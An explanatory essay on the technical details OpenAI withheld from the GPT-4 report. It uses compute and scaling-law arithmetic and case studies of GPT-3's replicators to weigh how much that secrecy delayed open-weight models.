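# The GPT-4 technical report's withheld details and how long open models took to catch up

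## What a developer needs to reproduce another's language model

OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model, in March 2023. The accompanying technical report gave test results but left out the model's architecture, size, training data and training computation. GPT-4 is a closed model, which means that outsiders can use it only through its developer's service. An open-weight model ("open model" for short) has trained parameters that anyone can download, and developers of open models took more than a year to match GPT-4. Whether the omissions contributed much to that delay depends on what a developer needs to build an equivalent model and how much of it a document can convey.

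### Parameters, tokens and training

A language model takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words or pieces of words. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a collection of web pages for its experiments that contained 16.2 billion words, or 22.9 billion tokens, which is about 1.4 tokens per word.

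A language model computes the probability of each possible next token through a long series of multiplications and additions. The adjustable numbers in this calculation are called parameters, or weights, and they start out random. Developers train the model by running text through it, comparing its probabilities with the actual next token, calculating which small change to each parameter would have made that token more likely, and making those changes. The error, or loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text.

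Most of a language model's training happens in pre-training, one long run over a very large body of general text. OpenAI's GPT-3, as *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described it, had only this stage. Users got it to do a task by writing an instruction or a few dozen worked examples before the question, which left the model's parameters unchanged. Developers later added post-training, further training that makes a model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Reproducing one of these later models requires reproducing both stages.

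A language model's parameter count can be estimated from its number of layers and its width, which is how many numbers each layer uses to represent a token. Kaplan and colleagues give the count for a standard transformer as roughly 12 × layers × width². GPT-3 has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, so the formula gives 174 billion parameters, close to the 175 billion that Brown and colleagues report. A developer who wants to keep a model's size secret therefore has to keep the number of layers and the width secret too.

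### The arithmetic of a training run

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). A short rule estimates it:

C ≈ 6ND

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. When a token passes forward through the model, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 operations. The backward pass, which works out how each parameter should change, costs about twice as much and adds 4. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the sum is

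6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹) = 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP.

Training GPT-3 would take about ten years on a machine that did a million billion operations a second. The appendix to "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" lists the total as 3.14 × 10²³ operations, calculated from 174.6 billion parameters rather than the rounded 175 billion.

The rule omits the operations that compare tokens with one another, which Brown and colleagues put at usually under 10% of the total for the models they analysed. It also covers only the final run, not the trial runs and failures before it, which can cost more than the run itself. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of case studies by Ben Cottier with data up to November 2022, puts the compute for GPT-3's final run at $12 million (range $5–33 million) and for the whole project at $49 million (range $15–130 million).

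GPT-3 is a dense model, which means it uses all its parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. A small component called the router chooses which blocks of parameters the token passes through. For these models, N in the rule has to be the number of active parameters. Qwen3-235B-A22B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 235 billion parameters, of which 22 billion are active, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps records of AI models. Each token therefore takes about an eighth as much compute to train on as it did with GPT-3, although Qwen3 is the larger model. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which by the rule implies some 36 trillion tokens. An outsider who knew the token count and the total size but assumed the model was dense would overestimate the compute more than tenfold.

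### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's error from its size, data or compute. Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters and found that loss fell along smooth power laws: doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95, as long as data is not the bottleneck. A later version, which Hoffmann and colleagues fitted in 2022 in work on DeepMind's model Chinchilla and which *Fast and Simplex* (2025) restates, has size and data in one formula:

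L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which no model can remove because language itself is unpredictable. The second term is the penalty for having a finite model, and the third is the penalty for having finite data. With a fixed compute budget, reducing one penalty increases the other, since C ≈ 6ND means that more parameters leave fewer tokens. The formula gives the split with the lowest total loss. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that the optimal model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, so most of any new budget should go into a bigger model. Hoffmann's team found that tokens should grow in proportion to parameters, which makes each grow as the square root of compute. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team also left the parameters that encode the vocabulary and token positions out of its count, while Hoffmann's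 team counted all parameters.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) lists the figures for GPT-3 and for two models that DeepMind trained with nearly equal compute budgets but allocated in opposite ways (the ratios are calculated from those figures).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.14 × 10²³ |
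| Gopher | 280 billion | 325 billion | 1.2 | 5.46 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.34 trillion | 19 | 5.63 × 10²³ |

Rethink Priorities estimates that using the Chinchilla formula to split compute between parameters and data cuts the compute needed for an equivalent of GPT-3 to about a third. A follower can therefore save a lot of compute from one published formula, which in this case came from a competitor of OpenAI. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that recent open models are trained on about 20 times more data per parameter than the Chinchilla optimum, presumably because smaller models are cheaper to run.

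"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (Kaplan et al.) reports that, with the parameter count fixed, the ratio of width to depth can vary by a factor of 40 with little effect on the loss. A developer can therefore guess another model's exact shape wrong and lose little. But the experiments compared shapes of dense networks, so they don't show whether wrong guesses about a mixture-of-experts design or the choice of data would matter as little.

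Loss is also a poor way to compare models from different companies, because its value depends on how each developer splits text into tokens. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) fits the same kind of formula to the share of test problems a model solves, which is what developers compare in practice. Two tests, MMLU and HumanEval, recur in the history of GPT-4 and its followers. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduces MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and estimates that experts would score about 89.8% on it. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduces HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written programming problems in which a model's answer counts only if the program passes a set of automatic checks.

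### Weights, method and data

A developer can release a model's weights, training method, or training data without releasing the other two.

Weights let other people run and adapt a model, so for many purposes they do not need to reproduce it. The weights also reveal the architecture, including the number of layers, but not the training text or training settings.

The method consists of the model's design and its training procedure. Brown and colleagues published GPT-3's method in some detail, including layer counts, batch sizes and learning rates (how far each training step moves the parameters) for eight model sizes. OpenAI kept GPT-3's weights private and sold access to the model.

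A developer needs the training text itself, and a description of it is less useful. Brown and colleagues give the share of GPT-3's training mixture that came from each source, including 60% from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They explain how they trained a classifier to favour pages that resembled a better collection, and how filtering reduced the archive from 45 terabytes to 570 gigabytes. A reader could imitate these steps. But they identify two collections of books, which together made up 16% of the mixture, only as Books1 and Books2, so a reader would have to guess what those contain.

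### What a follower needs

To match a model without its weights, a developer needs to know that the result is possible. It also needs a design, a recipe for the data, engineers who can carry out a very large training run, and the chips and money for it.

A report that contains only test scores still shows that the result is possible, which may be more useful than it sounds. According to Rethink Priorities, DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and chips for a model like GPT-3. They seem to have lacked the insight that such a model would be so useful and that scaling up pays off so predictably. The study lists publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped the followers up. Cottier guesses that if the papers on GPT-3 and on scaling laws had never appeared, it would have taken about six months for somebody else to discover either the abilities or the laws,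 with a range of one to eighteen months.

A technical report can fully disclose a model's design and data recipe if its publisher wants to, but it can convey only part of the skill needed to train the model. A report can list the settings that worked, and published software can convey more, but someone still has to keep a large cluster of chips busy for weeks and notice when a run is going wrong. Rethink Priorities estimates that the core team for a model like GPT-3 needs at least two years of collective experience with models of a billion parameters or more. A larger budget can make up for some missing skill. With about $2 million for compute, only the top three to seven laboratories had the talent and hardware to replicate GPT-3, whereas with $10 million, about four people with two years' collective experience would be enough because they could afford more failed attempts.

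However much a report discloses, a developer still needs chips to reproduce the model. In the same study, compute for an average project of this kind costs about 16 times as much as salaries and about 31 times as much as gathering the raw training text for GPT-3. Salaries understate how hard it is to find qualified people. Cottier therefore ranks access to compute as the main obstacle and expertise as the next, with data and ideas well behind.

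Secrecy about method may matter more than this ranking suggests. Cottier places ideas so low because most of them had become public. His cases come from a period when the leading laboratories still published a good deal, so they cannot show how high ideas would rank once those laboratories stopped, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.

### The catch-up lag

The catch-up lag is the time from a closed model's release to the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on a stated measure. Time magazine, reporting on a study by Epoch AI, put the lag between GPT-4 and Meta's open model Llama 3.1 405B at about 16 months. Any such figure depends on three choices as well as the two release dates.

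The length of the lag depends partly on whether it is counted from the end of training or from release. A developer has a model from the day training ends, but outsiders learn of it later. Rethink Priorities estimates that OpenAI held back the GPT-3 paper for four months after it could have been ready, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper for nine, in both cases partly to delay wide access to a powerful model. Counting from the end of training adds those months to the lag. This may be the better measure for a question about secrecy, since outsiders don't even know that a hidden model exists. Release dates have the advantage of being public.

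The estimated gap between open and closed models depends on the measure. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI combines from many benchmarks, the best open models of early 2026 trailed the closed ones by four months on average. Epoch AI puts the gap at six to seven months on computer-security tasks and about seven on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The estimate also depends on what counts as a match. Because the scores are statistically uncertain, Epoch AI counts an open model as level if it scores higher in at least 5% of simulated draws. *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* reports in its method text that requiring a strictly higher score would increase the average gap from four months to six.

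Time defines an open model as one that anyone can download, modify and use for almost any purpose, but many downloadable models have a licence that forbids some uses. Epoch AI labels Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese company Moonshot, "restricted use" and its successor, Kimi K2.5, "unrestricted". Rethink Priorities counts 23 months from GPT-3 to an equally good model with released weights, Meta's OPT-175B, but Meta gave those weights only to researchers it approved. Cottier also applied a harder test, which required a model that was uncontroversially better than GPT-3 and that anyone could download immediately. In mid-November 2022, more than 29 months after the GPT-3 paper, he was 90% confident that no such model existed.

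## GPT-3: how long others took when the method was published

The GPT-3 paper of May 2020 disclosed most of the training recipe, including the number of passes training made through each text source, which ranged from 0.43 to 3.4. OpenAI withheld the weights, the dataset and the training software. Because the method was public, the time others took to catch up with GPT-3 gives a rough baseline for GPT-4.

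Ben Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities is the most detailed account of that history. He defined a GPT-3-like model as a dense model that learned to predict text, took at least 10²³ FLOP to train (about a third of GPT-3's total) and had enough data to roughly follow the scaling laws. He set the threshold in compute because outsiders can estimate it from published parameter and token counts, while test scores are hard to compare between models in different languages, such as Chinese and English.

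Cottier studied nine models in detail, and seven meet the definition, including GPT-3, Gopher, Google's PaLM and Meta's OPT-175B. The other two, which do not meet the definition, are PanGu-alpha, from Huawei and several Chinese institutions, and GPT-NeoX-20B, from the independent research collective EleutherAI. PanGu-alpha has 207 billion parameters, more than GPT-3, but it was trained on only about 40 billion tokens, which works out at 5 × 10²² FLOP. In a quicker survey that ran to September 2022, Cottier found 13 models that met the definition.

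He spent about 500 hours on the project and consulted some 30 experts. He says that many of the estimates span a factor of ten, and that many of the conclusions rely more on argument and intuition than on hard evidence.

### The closed followers

The table gives Cottier's estimates of when the main followers finished training, the dates outsiders learned of them, and his judgement of their quality.

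| Model | Developer | Training finished | Announced | Weights | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2020 | December 2021 | closed | better |
| HyperClova | Naver (South Korea) | May 2021 | May 2021 | closed | plausibly as good |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs (Israel) | June 2021 | August 2021 | closed | similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur (China) | July 2021 | October 2021 | closed | probably as good, in Chinese |
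| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Baidu (China) | September 2021 | December 2021 | closed | probably as good, in Chinese |
| PaLM | Google | November 2021 | April 2022 | closed | better |
| OPT-175B | Meta | January 2022 | May 2022 | on approval | slightly worse on tests |
| BLOOM | BigScience | July 2022 | July 2022 | open to anyone | similar (later revised to worse) |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua University (China) | August 2022 | August 2022 | on approval | probably better |

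Rethink Priorities counts seven months from GPT-3's publication to the end of training for Gopher, the first better model. This measures how fast a well-equipped rival could respond to the published work. The two models were announced about 18 months apart. Cottier guesses, with low confidence, that OpenAI finished training GPT-3 in October 2019, which would put the ends of the two training runs 14 months apart.

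Gopher was also an unusually fast follower. Nobody announced a comparable model until Naver did so a year after the GPT-3 paper, and Google, which had at least as much money and hardware as DeepMind, took about 18 months to train something better. Most developers of closed followers changed the size, the language or the way of splitting text into tokens rather than copying GPT-3 exactly, presumably because a near-duplicate earns less attention than a new model. The field also included smaller companies such as AI21 Labs, which had raised a reported $34.5 million before it announced Jurassic-1-Jumbo, so a training run costing millions was a very large risk for it.

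### The open-weight followers

Meta set out to replicate GPT-3 and released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper. The training code was open to everyone, but Meta asked people requesting the weights for at least one relevant research publication. Cottier guessed that about a thousand people could qualify.

Meta spent very little of the 23 months building the model. Cottier estimates that the whole project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. Since training ended in January 2022, Meta probably began in the autumn of 2021, about 17 months after the method was published. It released the model four months after training ended. With its resources, Meta could presumably have started earlier, so the lag depends heavily on when somebody with enough money decided that an open copy was worth making.

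It is doubtful that OPT-175B matched GPT-3. On the 14 benchmarks that both models had taken, its accuracy was about 2% lower on average, which just met Rethink Priorities' threshold for an equally good model. Cottier calls that threshold somewhat arbitrary, and he chose it partly because Meta had described the two models as comparable. Readers of the study objected that people who had worked with OPT-175B found it much worse than GPT-3 in practice. Those users may have been comparing it with a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had improved since 2020, but Cottier didn't think this explained much, because Meta's main comparison seems to have used the scores from the original GPT-3 paper where it could. In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B and BLOOM were both very likely significantly less capable than GPT-3 overall. He also told readers that if he were starting again, he probably would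 not count OPT-175B as a successful replication.

BLOOM came from BigScience, an open collaboration that the AI company Hugging Face started with French research bodies. French state agencies paid for computing time worth about €3 million on a public supercomputer. Anyone could download BLOOM immediately, which makes it the first fully open model of this class. But if Cottier's later note is right, it didn't match GPT-3 either.

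The evidence that GLM-130B matched GPT-3 in quality is stronger. Its developers reported that it beat GPT-3 by about one percentage point on MMLU, four on LAMBADA (a test of predicting the last word of a passage) and nine on a small version of BIG-bench, a varied collection of language tasks. Cottier suspected that they had picked favourable tests, but still thought the model was probably better than GPT-3 overall. He says he spent about two hours looking into it. The announcement described the weights as publicly available, but in October 2022 the university was still asking people to apply for them.

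The 23-month figure is generous to the followers because it counts a gated model that was probably worse than GPT-3. August 2022, 26 months after the paper, is a more defensible date for an equal model whose weights outsiders could get. Cottier's test requires a clearly better model that anyone could download, and no model had met it more than 29 months after the paper. All of these lags are longer than the roughly 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

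### Compute and skill

Cottier ranked compute as the main obstacle, ahead of skill, partly because every developer that succeeded had roughly $1–10 million to spend on it. Rethink Priorities was 85% confident that in the two years after the GPT-3 paper, only AI companies with more than $10 million in capital had built comparable models, either alone or with universities and state bodies.

The cost of training such a model fell steeply in the meantime. Cottier estimates that OPT-175B's final training run cost $1.7 million, against $12 million for GPT-3, and that the project's total compute bill was $6 million, against $49 million. Better chips explain much of this. OpenAI used Nvidia's V100, with a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and Meta used the A100, with 312 trillion. OpenAI reportedly got 21% of the peak speed out of its chips and Meta 47%. That works out to about 26 trillion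 useful operations a second per chip for GPT-3 and 147 trillion for OPT-175B, a gain of 5.6 times. Developers may not all measure utilisation in the same way, so the gain from higher utilisation is less certain than the gain from faster chips.

A better recipe could have cut the bill again. Cottier put GPT-3's parameters and tokens into the formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted for Chinchilla,

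L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

which gives a predicted loss of about 2.00. He then looked for the smallest amount of compute that reaches the same loss and found 1.05 × 10²³ FLOP, with 15 billion parameters and 1.17 trillion tokens. For a developer that owned its chips, the final run would cost about $290,000. Equal loss doesn't guarantee equal performance on particular tasks, but the estimate suggests how far the barrier had moved by the end of 2022. DeepMind published the formula in March 2022, after Meta had finished training.

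Some of the evidence that compute mattered more than skill comes from EleutherAI, which set out to replicate GPT-3 when it was founded. The cloud company CoreWeave let the group use its chips for free in return for testing them, but CoreWeave's budget and a chip shortage limited how many it could provide. The resulting model had 20 billion parameters, used about a sixth of GPT-3's compute and performed significantly worse.

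Sid Black, the model's main developer, disputed that the group also lacked the skill. He told Cottier that with more chips it probably could have built the full-size model, and after reading a draft of the study he put the chance that it already had the necessary talent at 40–50%. Cottier thought this was overconfident because the group never found out what goes wrong at that scale, but he gave it more than a 20% chance of having succeeded by February 2022 if it had had enough compute from the start. Stella Biderman, another leading contributor, was also cautious, saying they had "probably got a bit lucky" even with the smaller model. If Black is right, the failure reflects limited access to chips and is little evidence of how scarce the skill was.

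Other companies' software made the skill easier to acquire. OpenAI had not released its training code, but in September 2019 Nvidia had published Megatron-LM, a set of programs for splitting a large model across many chips. In 2021, Nvidia's researchers explained how to extend the method to thousands of chips. Meta, AI21 Labs, EleutherAI and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM. Nvidia had a commercial reason to give the software away, because it sells the chips that such models run on.

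### What publication was worth

Cottier also estimated how much individual disclosures helped. Developers run trials to find good hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. He guessed that this search takes about 16% of a project's compute and that a follower could avoid half of it by borrowing settings from other published models. He therefore estimated that publishing GPT-3's own settings saved a replicator about 8% of its compute (range 1–20%). Rethink Priorities estimates that EleutherAI saved about a month by copying them.

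The things OpenAI withheld delayed the followers somewhat more. Cottier estimates that the lack of public training code delayed EleutherAI by two months and Meta by two weeks, and that the lack of a large enough dataset, and of code to prepare one, delayed EleutherAI by another four weeks. EleutherAI's contributors were mostly part-time and worked on the model for over a year. Meta's two-week delay was a trivial part of its 23 months.

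These estimates suggest that secrecy about code and data adds weeks or a few months. They don't show how much secrecy about everything would add, because in all nine cases the developers published the architecture and the details of training. The estimated value of each missing piece also assumes that the other pieces were available.

The most valuable information to come out of OpenAI may have been that GPT-3 worked so well. Rethink Priorities identifies this as the main thing DeepMind and Google lacked. Cottier's best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 brought forward DeepMind's and Google's work on larger models by six months, with a range of one to eighteen months.

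Cottier started by estimating how early GPT-3 had arrived. The average trend in training compute implied that a model of its size would appear 25 months later than it did, the upper edge of the trend implied two months later, and one researcher he asked said about a year. Weighting these at 30%, 50% and 20% gives 11 months. He then shortened the figure after talking to people from the two companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019, said DeepMind had begun scaling up its language models soon after he joined, but that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push". Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, thought GPT-3 was impressive engineering but not especially surprising. Two recollections are weak evidence for an estimate in months, and Cottier could not tell whether the push came from the paper, from inside knowledge or from the excitement that followed.

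The timing of that excitement is a reason to doubt that the paper was its main cause. OpenAI published the paper without its usual blog post, and for about six weeks Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1–2% of their later peak. Searches jumped in mid-July 2020, when people with early access to the model began posting examples on Twitter, including working code it had written. A developer that withholds every technical detail can still reveal this insight by letting people use the product.

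### Delays, and a forecast

OpenAI also held back the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind held back the Gopher paper by about nine. Cottier subtracted about three months for preparing a paper from the estimated time between the end of training and publication, which was seven months for GPT-3 and twelve for Gopher. Rethink Priorities judges that both delays probably slowed other developers significantly, but gives no figure for the effect.

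The dates in the table give some reason to doubt this for Gopher. Naver, AI21 Labs, Inspur, Baidu and Google had all finished training their models by the time DeepMind published in December 2021. They evidently didn't need the paper, though an earlier one might have helped them build better models or finish sooner. The delay to the GPT-3 paper is more likely to have mattered, because nobody outside OpenAI could see that scaling up had worked until the paper came out.

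Cottier ended the study in December 2022 by forecasting, with 70% confidence, that Google, DeepMind and OpenAI would on average publish less about their language models than they had over the previous three years. He expected that as the models improved, the companies would care more about keeping their lead and protecting commercial secrets, and worry more about misuse and attracting regulators. He also gave a 70% chance that over the next five years at least one developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread what it built. His example was Meta, although it had taken about two years to produce a model like GPT-3.

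He was less prepared for secrecy about design. He thought laboratories still had strong reasons to publish architectures and training settings, because other scientists trust results they can check and good researchers like to work where their results can be reproduced. About three months later, OpenAI released the GPT-4 report without the model's architecture or training settings.

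## What the GPT-4 report left out, and the reasons given

### Earlier steps away from publishing

OpenAI had been moving away from open publication for several years before GPT-4. It started in December 2015 as a non-profit. In its first public post, OpenAI (2015) wrote that its researchers would be "strongly encouraged to publish their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code", and that it would share any patents with the world. Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who signed the post, wrote that having no financial obligations would let the organisation put the public first. OpenAI later became a "capped profit" company so that it could raise billions of dollars, mostly from Microsoft, as Vincent recounts in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, an article for The Verge.

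A sentence in OpenAI's April 2018 Charter is more guarded. OpenAI was still publishing most of its research, but expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce this in future, and expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important. The sentence doesn't mention competition.

OpenAI first withheld a language model on safety grounds in February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it described GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of internet text. It published a paper and a much smaller model but kept back the full version because it feared malicious uses. It then released larger versions in stages, ending in November 2019 with the weights of the largest, which had 1.5 billion parameters. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its plan because it wanted to give the field a test case of a complete staged release,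 as it explained in *GPT-2 1.5B release*.

When OpenAI reported on the experiment about six months in, it knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions then available. Some of the groups that replicated the model also withheld their versions for a time. The episode shows that withholding weights offers little protection when the method is public and training is cheap. GPT-2 had less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters, so replicating it did not take the millions of dollars that later kept most developers from copying GPT-3.

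Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced". In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says it led the company to what he calls iterative deployment, releasing successive models so that society can adjust to each. OpenAI published GPT-3's method but never released its weights, and it withheld both for GPT-4.

### What OpenAI withheld

OpenAI published the 98-page *GPT-4 Technical Report* on 14 March 2023, the day it released the model. The report's second section, on scope and limitations, is two paragraphs long. It describes GPT-4 as a Transformer-style model (the same general family as GPT-3) that OpenAI trained to predict the next token, using publicly available data and data licensed from other companies. OpenAI then adjusted the model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a form of post-training in which people rate the model's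 answers and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. OpenAI gives no further details about the architecture (including model size), hardware, training compute, dataset construction or training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models.

The table compares this with what OpenAI had published about GPT-3 less than three years earlier.

| Detail | GPT-3 | GPT-4 |
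|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 175 billion | withheld |
| Layers and width | 96 and 12,288 | withheld |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | withheld |
| Training compute | 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | withheld |
| Learning rate and batch size | published | withheld |
| Data sources | named, with the share of each, though two book collections remain unidentified | public and licensed data, no names or shares |
| Chips | Nvidia V100 | withheld |

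Training a dense model takes compute roughly equal to six times its parameter count times its number of training tokens (C ≈ 6ND), so anyone who knows two of these quantities can estimate the third. A developer can therefore hide a dense model's size while disclosing either the token count or the compute, but not both, and OpenAI disclosed neither for GPT-4.

Jakub Pachocki, one of the researchers who led GPT-4's training, told a Fortune reporter that the model's greater size and the larger amount of pre-training data seemed to be part of the reason it made fewer factual errors (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*). A competitor could learn from this that OpenAI was still gaining from larger models and more data, but not how much it had increased either.

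In the second section, OpenAI said it planned to give further technical details to "additional third parties" who could advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of openness. It also said it was committed to independent auditing. OpenAI gave no date, named no recipients and did not commit to publishing anything, so the promise is very hard to check. It does not appear to have published who received the details or what they advised. It may still have kept the promise by briefing people in confidence.

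GPT-4's training data and compute were still largely undisclosed in May 2024, fourteen months after release. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's *OpenAI* (2024) grades what the company had disclosed about the model by then. Researchers at Stanford and other universities run the index, which awards one point for each of 100 items of information. OpenAI scored two out of ten on training data, for explaining how it curated the data and how it filtered out harmful material. It scored one out of seven on compute and its environmental effects, for naming Microsoft Azure as the owner of the hardware. The standard was lenient, since a token count or a compute total to one significant figure would have earned a point. For most of the zeros, the graders quoted the sentence from OpenAI's report about what it would not disclose.

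### What OpenAI disclosed

The report devotes much more space to test scores than to describing the model. GPT-4 answered 86.4% of the MMLU questions correctly, against 70.0% for its predecessor GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best system from any other developer, a version of Google's PaLM with further training. On HumanEval, it solved 67.0% of the programming problems, against 48.1% for GPT-3.5. OpenAI gave the model five worked examples before each MMLU question and none for HumanEval. OpenAI also gave GPT-4 exams designed for humans, including a simulated bar exam, where it scored around the top 10% of test takers and GPT-3.5 scored around the bottom 10%.

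These figures gave developers trying to match GPT-4 a public target. They also showed that a language model could perform this well. Rethink Priorities judged that kind of information the most useful to developers who built similar models after GPT-3.

The report's most technical disclosure concerns prediction. A run of GPT-4's size is too expensive to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to know from small runs how the large one would turn out. It fitted a scaling law of the form

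L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C the training compute and c the irreducible loss. The exponent b is negative, so the first term shrinks as compute grows. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that it had trained in the same way with at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute, and made its prediction shortly after the main run began, without using any partial results. The test text was OpenAI's own internal code, which was not in the training data. The final loss landed very close to the curve.

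OpenAI did not publish the values of a, b and c, and it gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's. On that scale, C equals 1 for GPT-4 itself, and the predicted loss is a + c. If b were −0.05, a purely illustrative value, a run with 1/10,000 of the compute would have a reducible loss about 1.6 times as large as GPT-4's. Readers cannot work out from this ratio how many operations either run took. They also cannot use the formula to work out how OpenAI divided the compute between parameters and tokens, because it includes only total compute.

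Developers care more about what a model can do than about its loss, so OpenAI also tried to predict results on HumanEval. The pass rate on a problem is the share of the model's attempts that pass the automatic checks. OpenAI found that

−E[log(pass rate)] = αC^(−k)

where E is the average over a set of problems, and α and k are positive constants. Here the small models used at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the result for the third-easiest group, where the prediction was very accurate. The others did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest group. The formula also needs problems that every model in the comparison can solve at least once in a large number of attempts, so it could not have predicted an ability that small models lack altogether.

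These results would give a developer trying to match GPT-4 some confidence that the returns to scale had held over another factor of ten thousand in compute, and that it could test a training recipe with little compute before committing to a large run. But OpenAI credits the predictability to "infrastructure and optimization methods" that it does not describe, so the developer would have to build its own.

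OpenAI was much more open about post-training. The report and the system card (a document on the model's risks, published with the report) explain how contractors wrote example answers and ranked others, and how OpenAI trained a reward model on the rankings to score new answers. They also explain how GPT-4 itself graded refusals, using a written rubric to classify each answer as, for example, a refusal in the desired style, an evasive refusal or prohibited content. OpenAI printed some of these rubrics in full. To reduce invented facts, it had GPT-4 list the errors in its own answer, rewrite the answer without them and check again, up to five times. The original and corrected versions then became a pair for training the reward model.

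The report gives more detail about RLHF than about pre-training. This fits OpenAI's Charter, in which the company had expected to share more safety research while publishing less of everything else. But RLHF contributed less to the test scores. OpenAI found that the model did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF, and concluded that its exam performance came mainly from pre-training. The report therefore explains a fair amount about making a model refuse requests, but very little about making one that could pass the bar exam.

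### The forecasters and the delay

The system card briefly discusses acceleration risk, OpenAI's term for the danger that releasing GPT-4 would set off a race in which developers lower their safety standards, spread bad norms and build powerful AI sooner. OpenAI gives this as one reason it spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and repeated revision before the launch.

OpenAI also recruited forecasters, chosen for their record in forecasting competitions, to estimate how changes to the release's timing, publicity and commercial terms would affect acceleration. They predicted that delaying GPT-4 by another six months or launching it more quietly than GPT-3 would reduce acceleration. OpenAI credits four people with this work, including Daniel Kokotajlo, who later became known for his forecasts of AI progress.

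OpenAI released the model without the further delay. It doubted that a quiet launch could do much, because it had learned from recent releases that low publicity has limited effect when a model offers new abilities that people can easily use. The surge of interest in GPT-3 after early users posted examples supports this. A separate exercise on international effects found that GPT-4's largest effect would be to raise demand for competing products in other countries. OpenAI listed scientists sharing tacit knowledge with each other as one of the factors that could speed up a race.

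The system card contains no numbers from the forecasters, so readers cannot tell how large an effect they expected or how much they disagreed, and OpenAI calls its approach experimental. The passage also does not mention withholding technical details as one of the options. The exercise is therefore some evidence that OpenAI took the risk of a race seriously, but almost no evidence that secrecy about the method would reduce that risk. Both measures the forecasters reportedly favoured would have put OpenAI at some commercial disadvantage, whereas secrecy suited its commercial interest.

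OpenAI had been revising GPT-4 and its release plans since early August 2022, so the time open models took to catch up is at least seven months longer if measured from the end of pre-training rather than from release.

### Competition first, safety later

Sutskever, by then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the secrecy on three occasions in the six weeks after the launch. He told Vincent that GPT-4 had taken "pretty much all of OpenAI working together for a very long time" and that many companies wanted to do the same thing. He said safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected this to change as models became capable of greater harm. He also put competition first when he spoke to Kahn, saying that "it is simply a competitive environment" and that OpenAI did not want commercial rivals to replicate its achievement quickly. He said limiting information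 for safety would become important with later models.

The third occasion was a talk at Stanford, a clip of which was published in April as Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023). The interviewer asked whether the decision was really driven by safety or by OpenAI's need to secure money from Microsoft and others. Sutskever answered that the current level of capability was "still not that high" and that the field was in a competitive phase. He argued that at some higher level of capability, releasing models openly would be obviously irresponsible. His example was a model that could set up a biological research laboratory on its own, handling the paperwork, hiring and experiments.

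There is good reason to believe OpenAI's chief scientist when he ranks competition ahead of safety as a reason for withholding details. He was in a position to know, he gave the same answer each time, and putting safety first would have made the company look more responsible. His answers also show how far OpenAI had moved from its Charter, in which it said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing.

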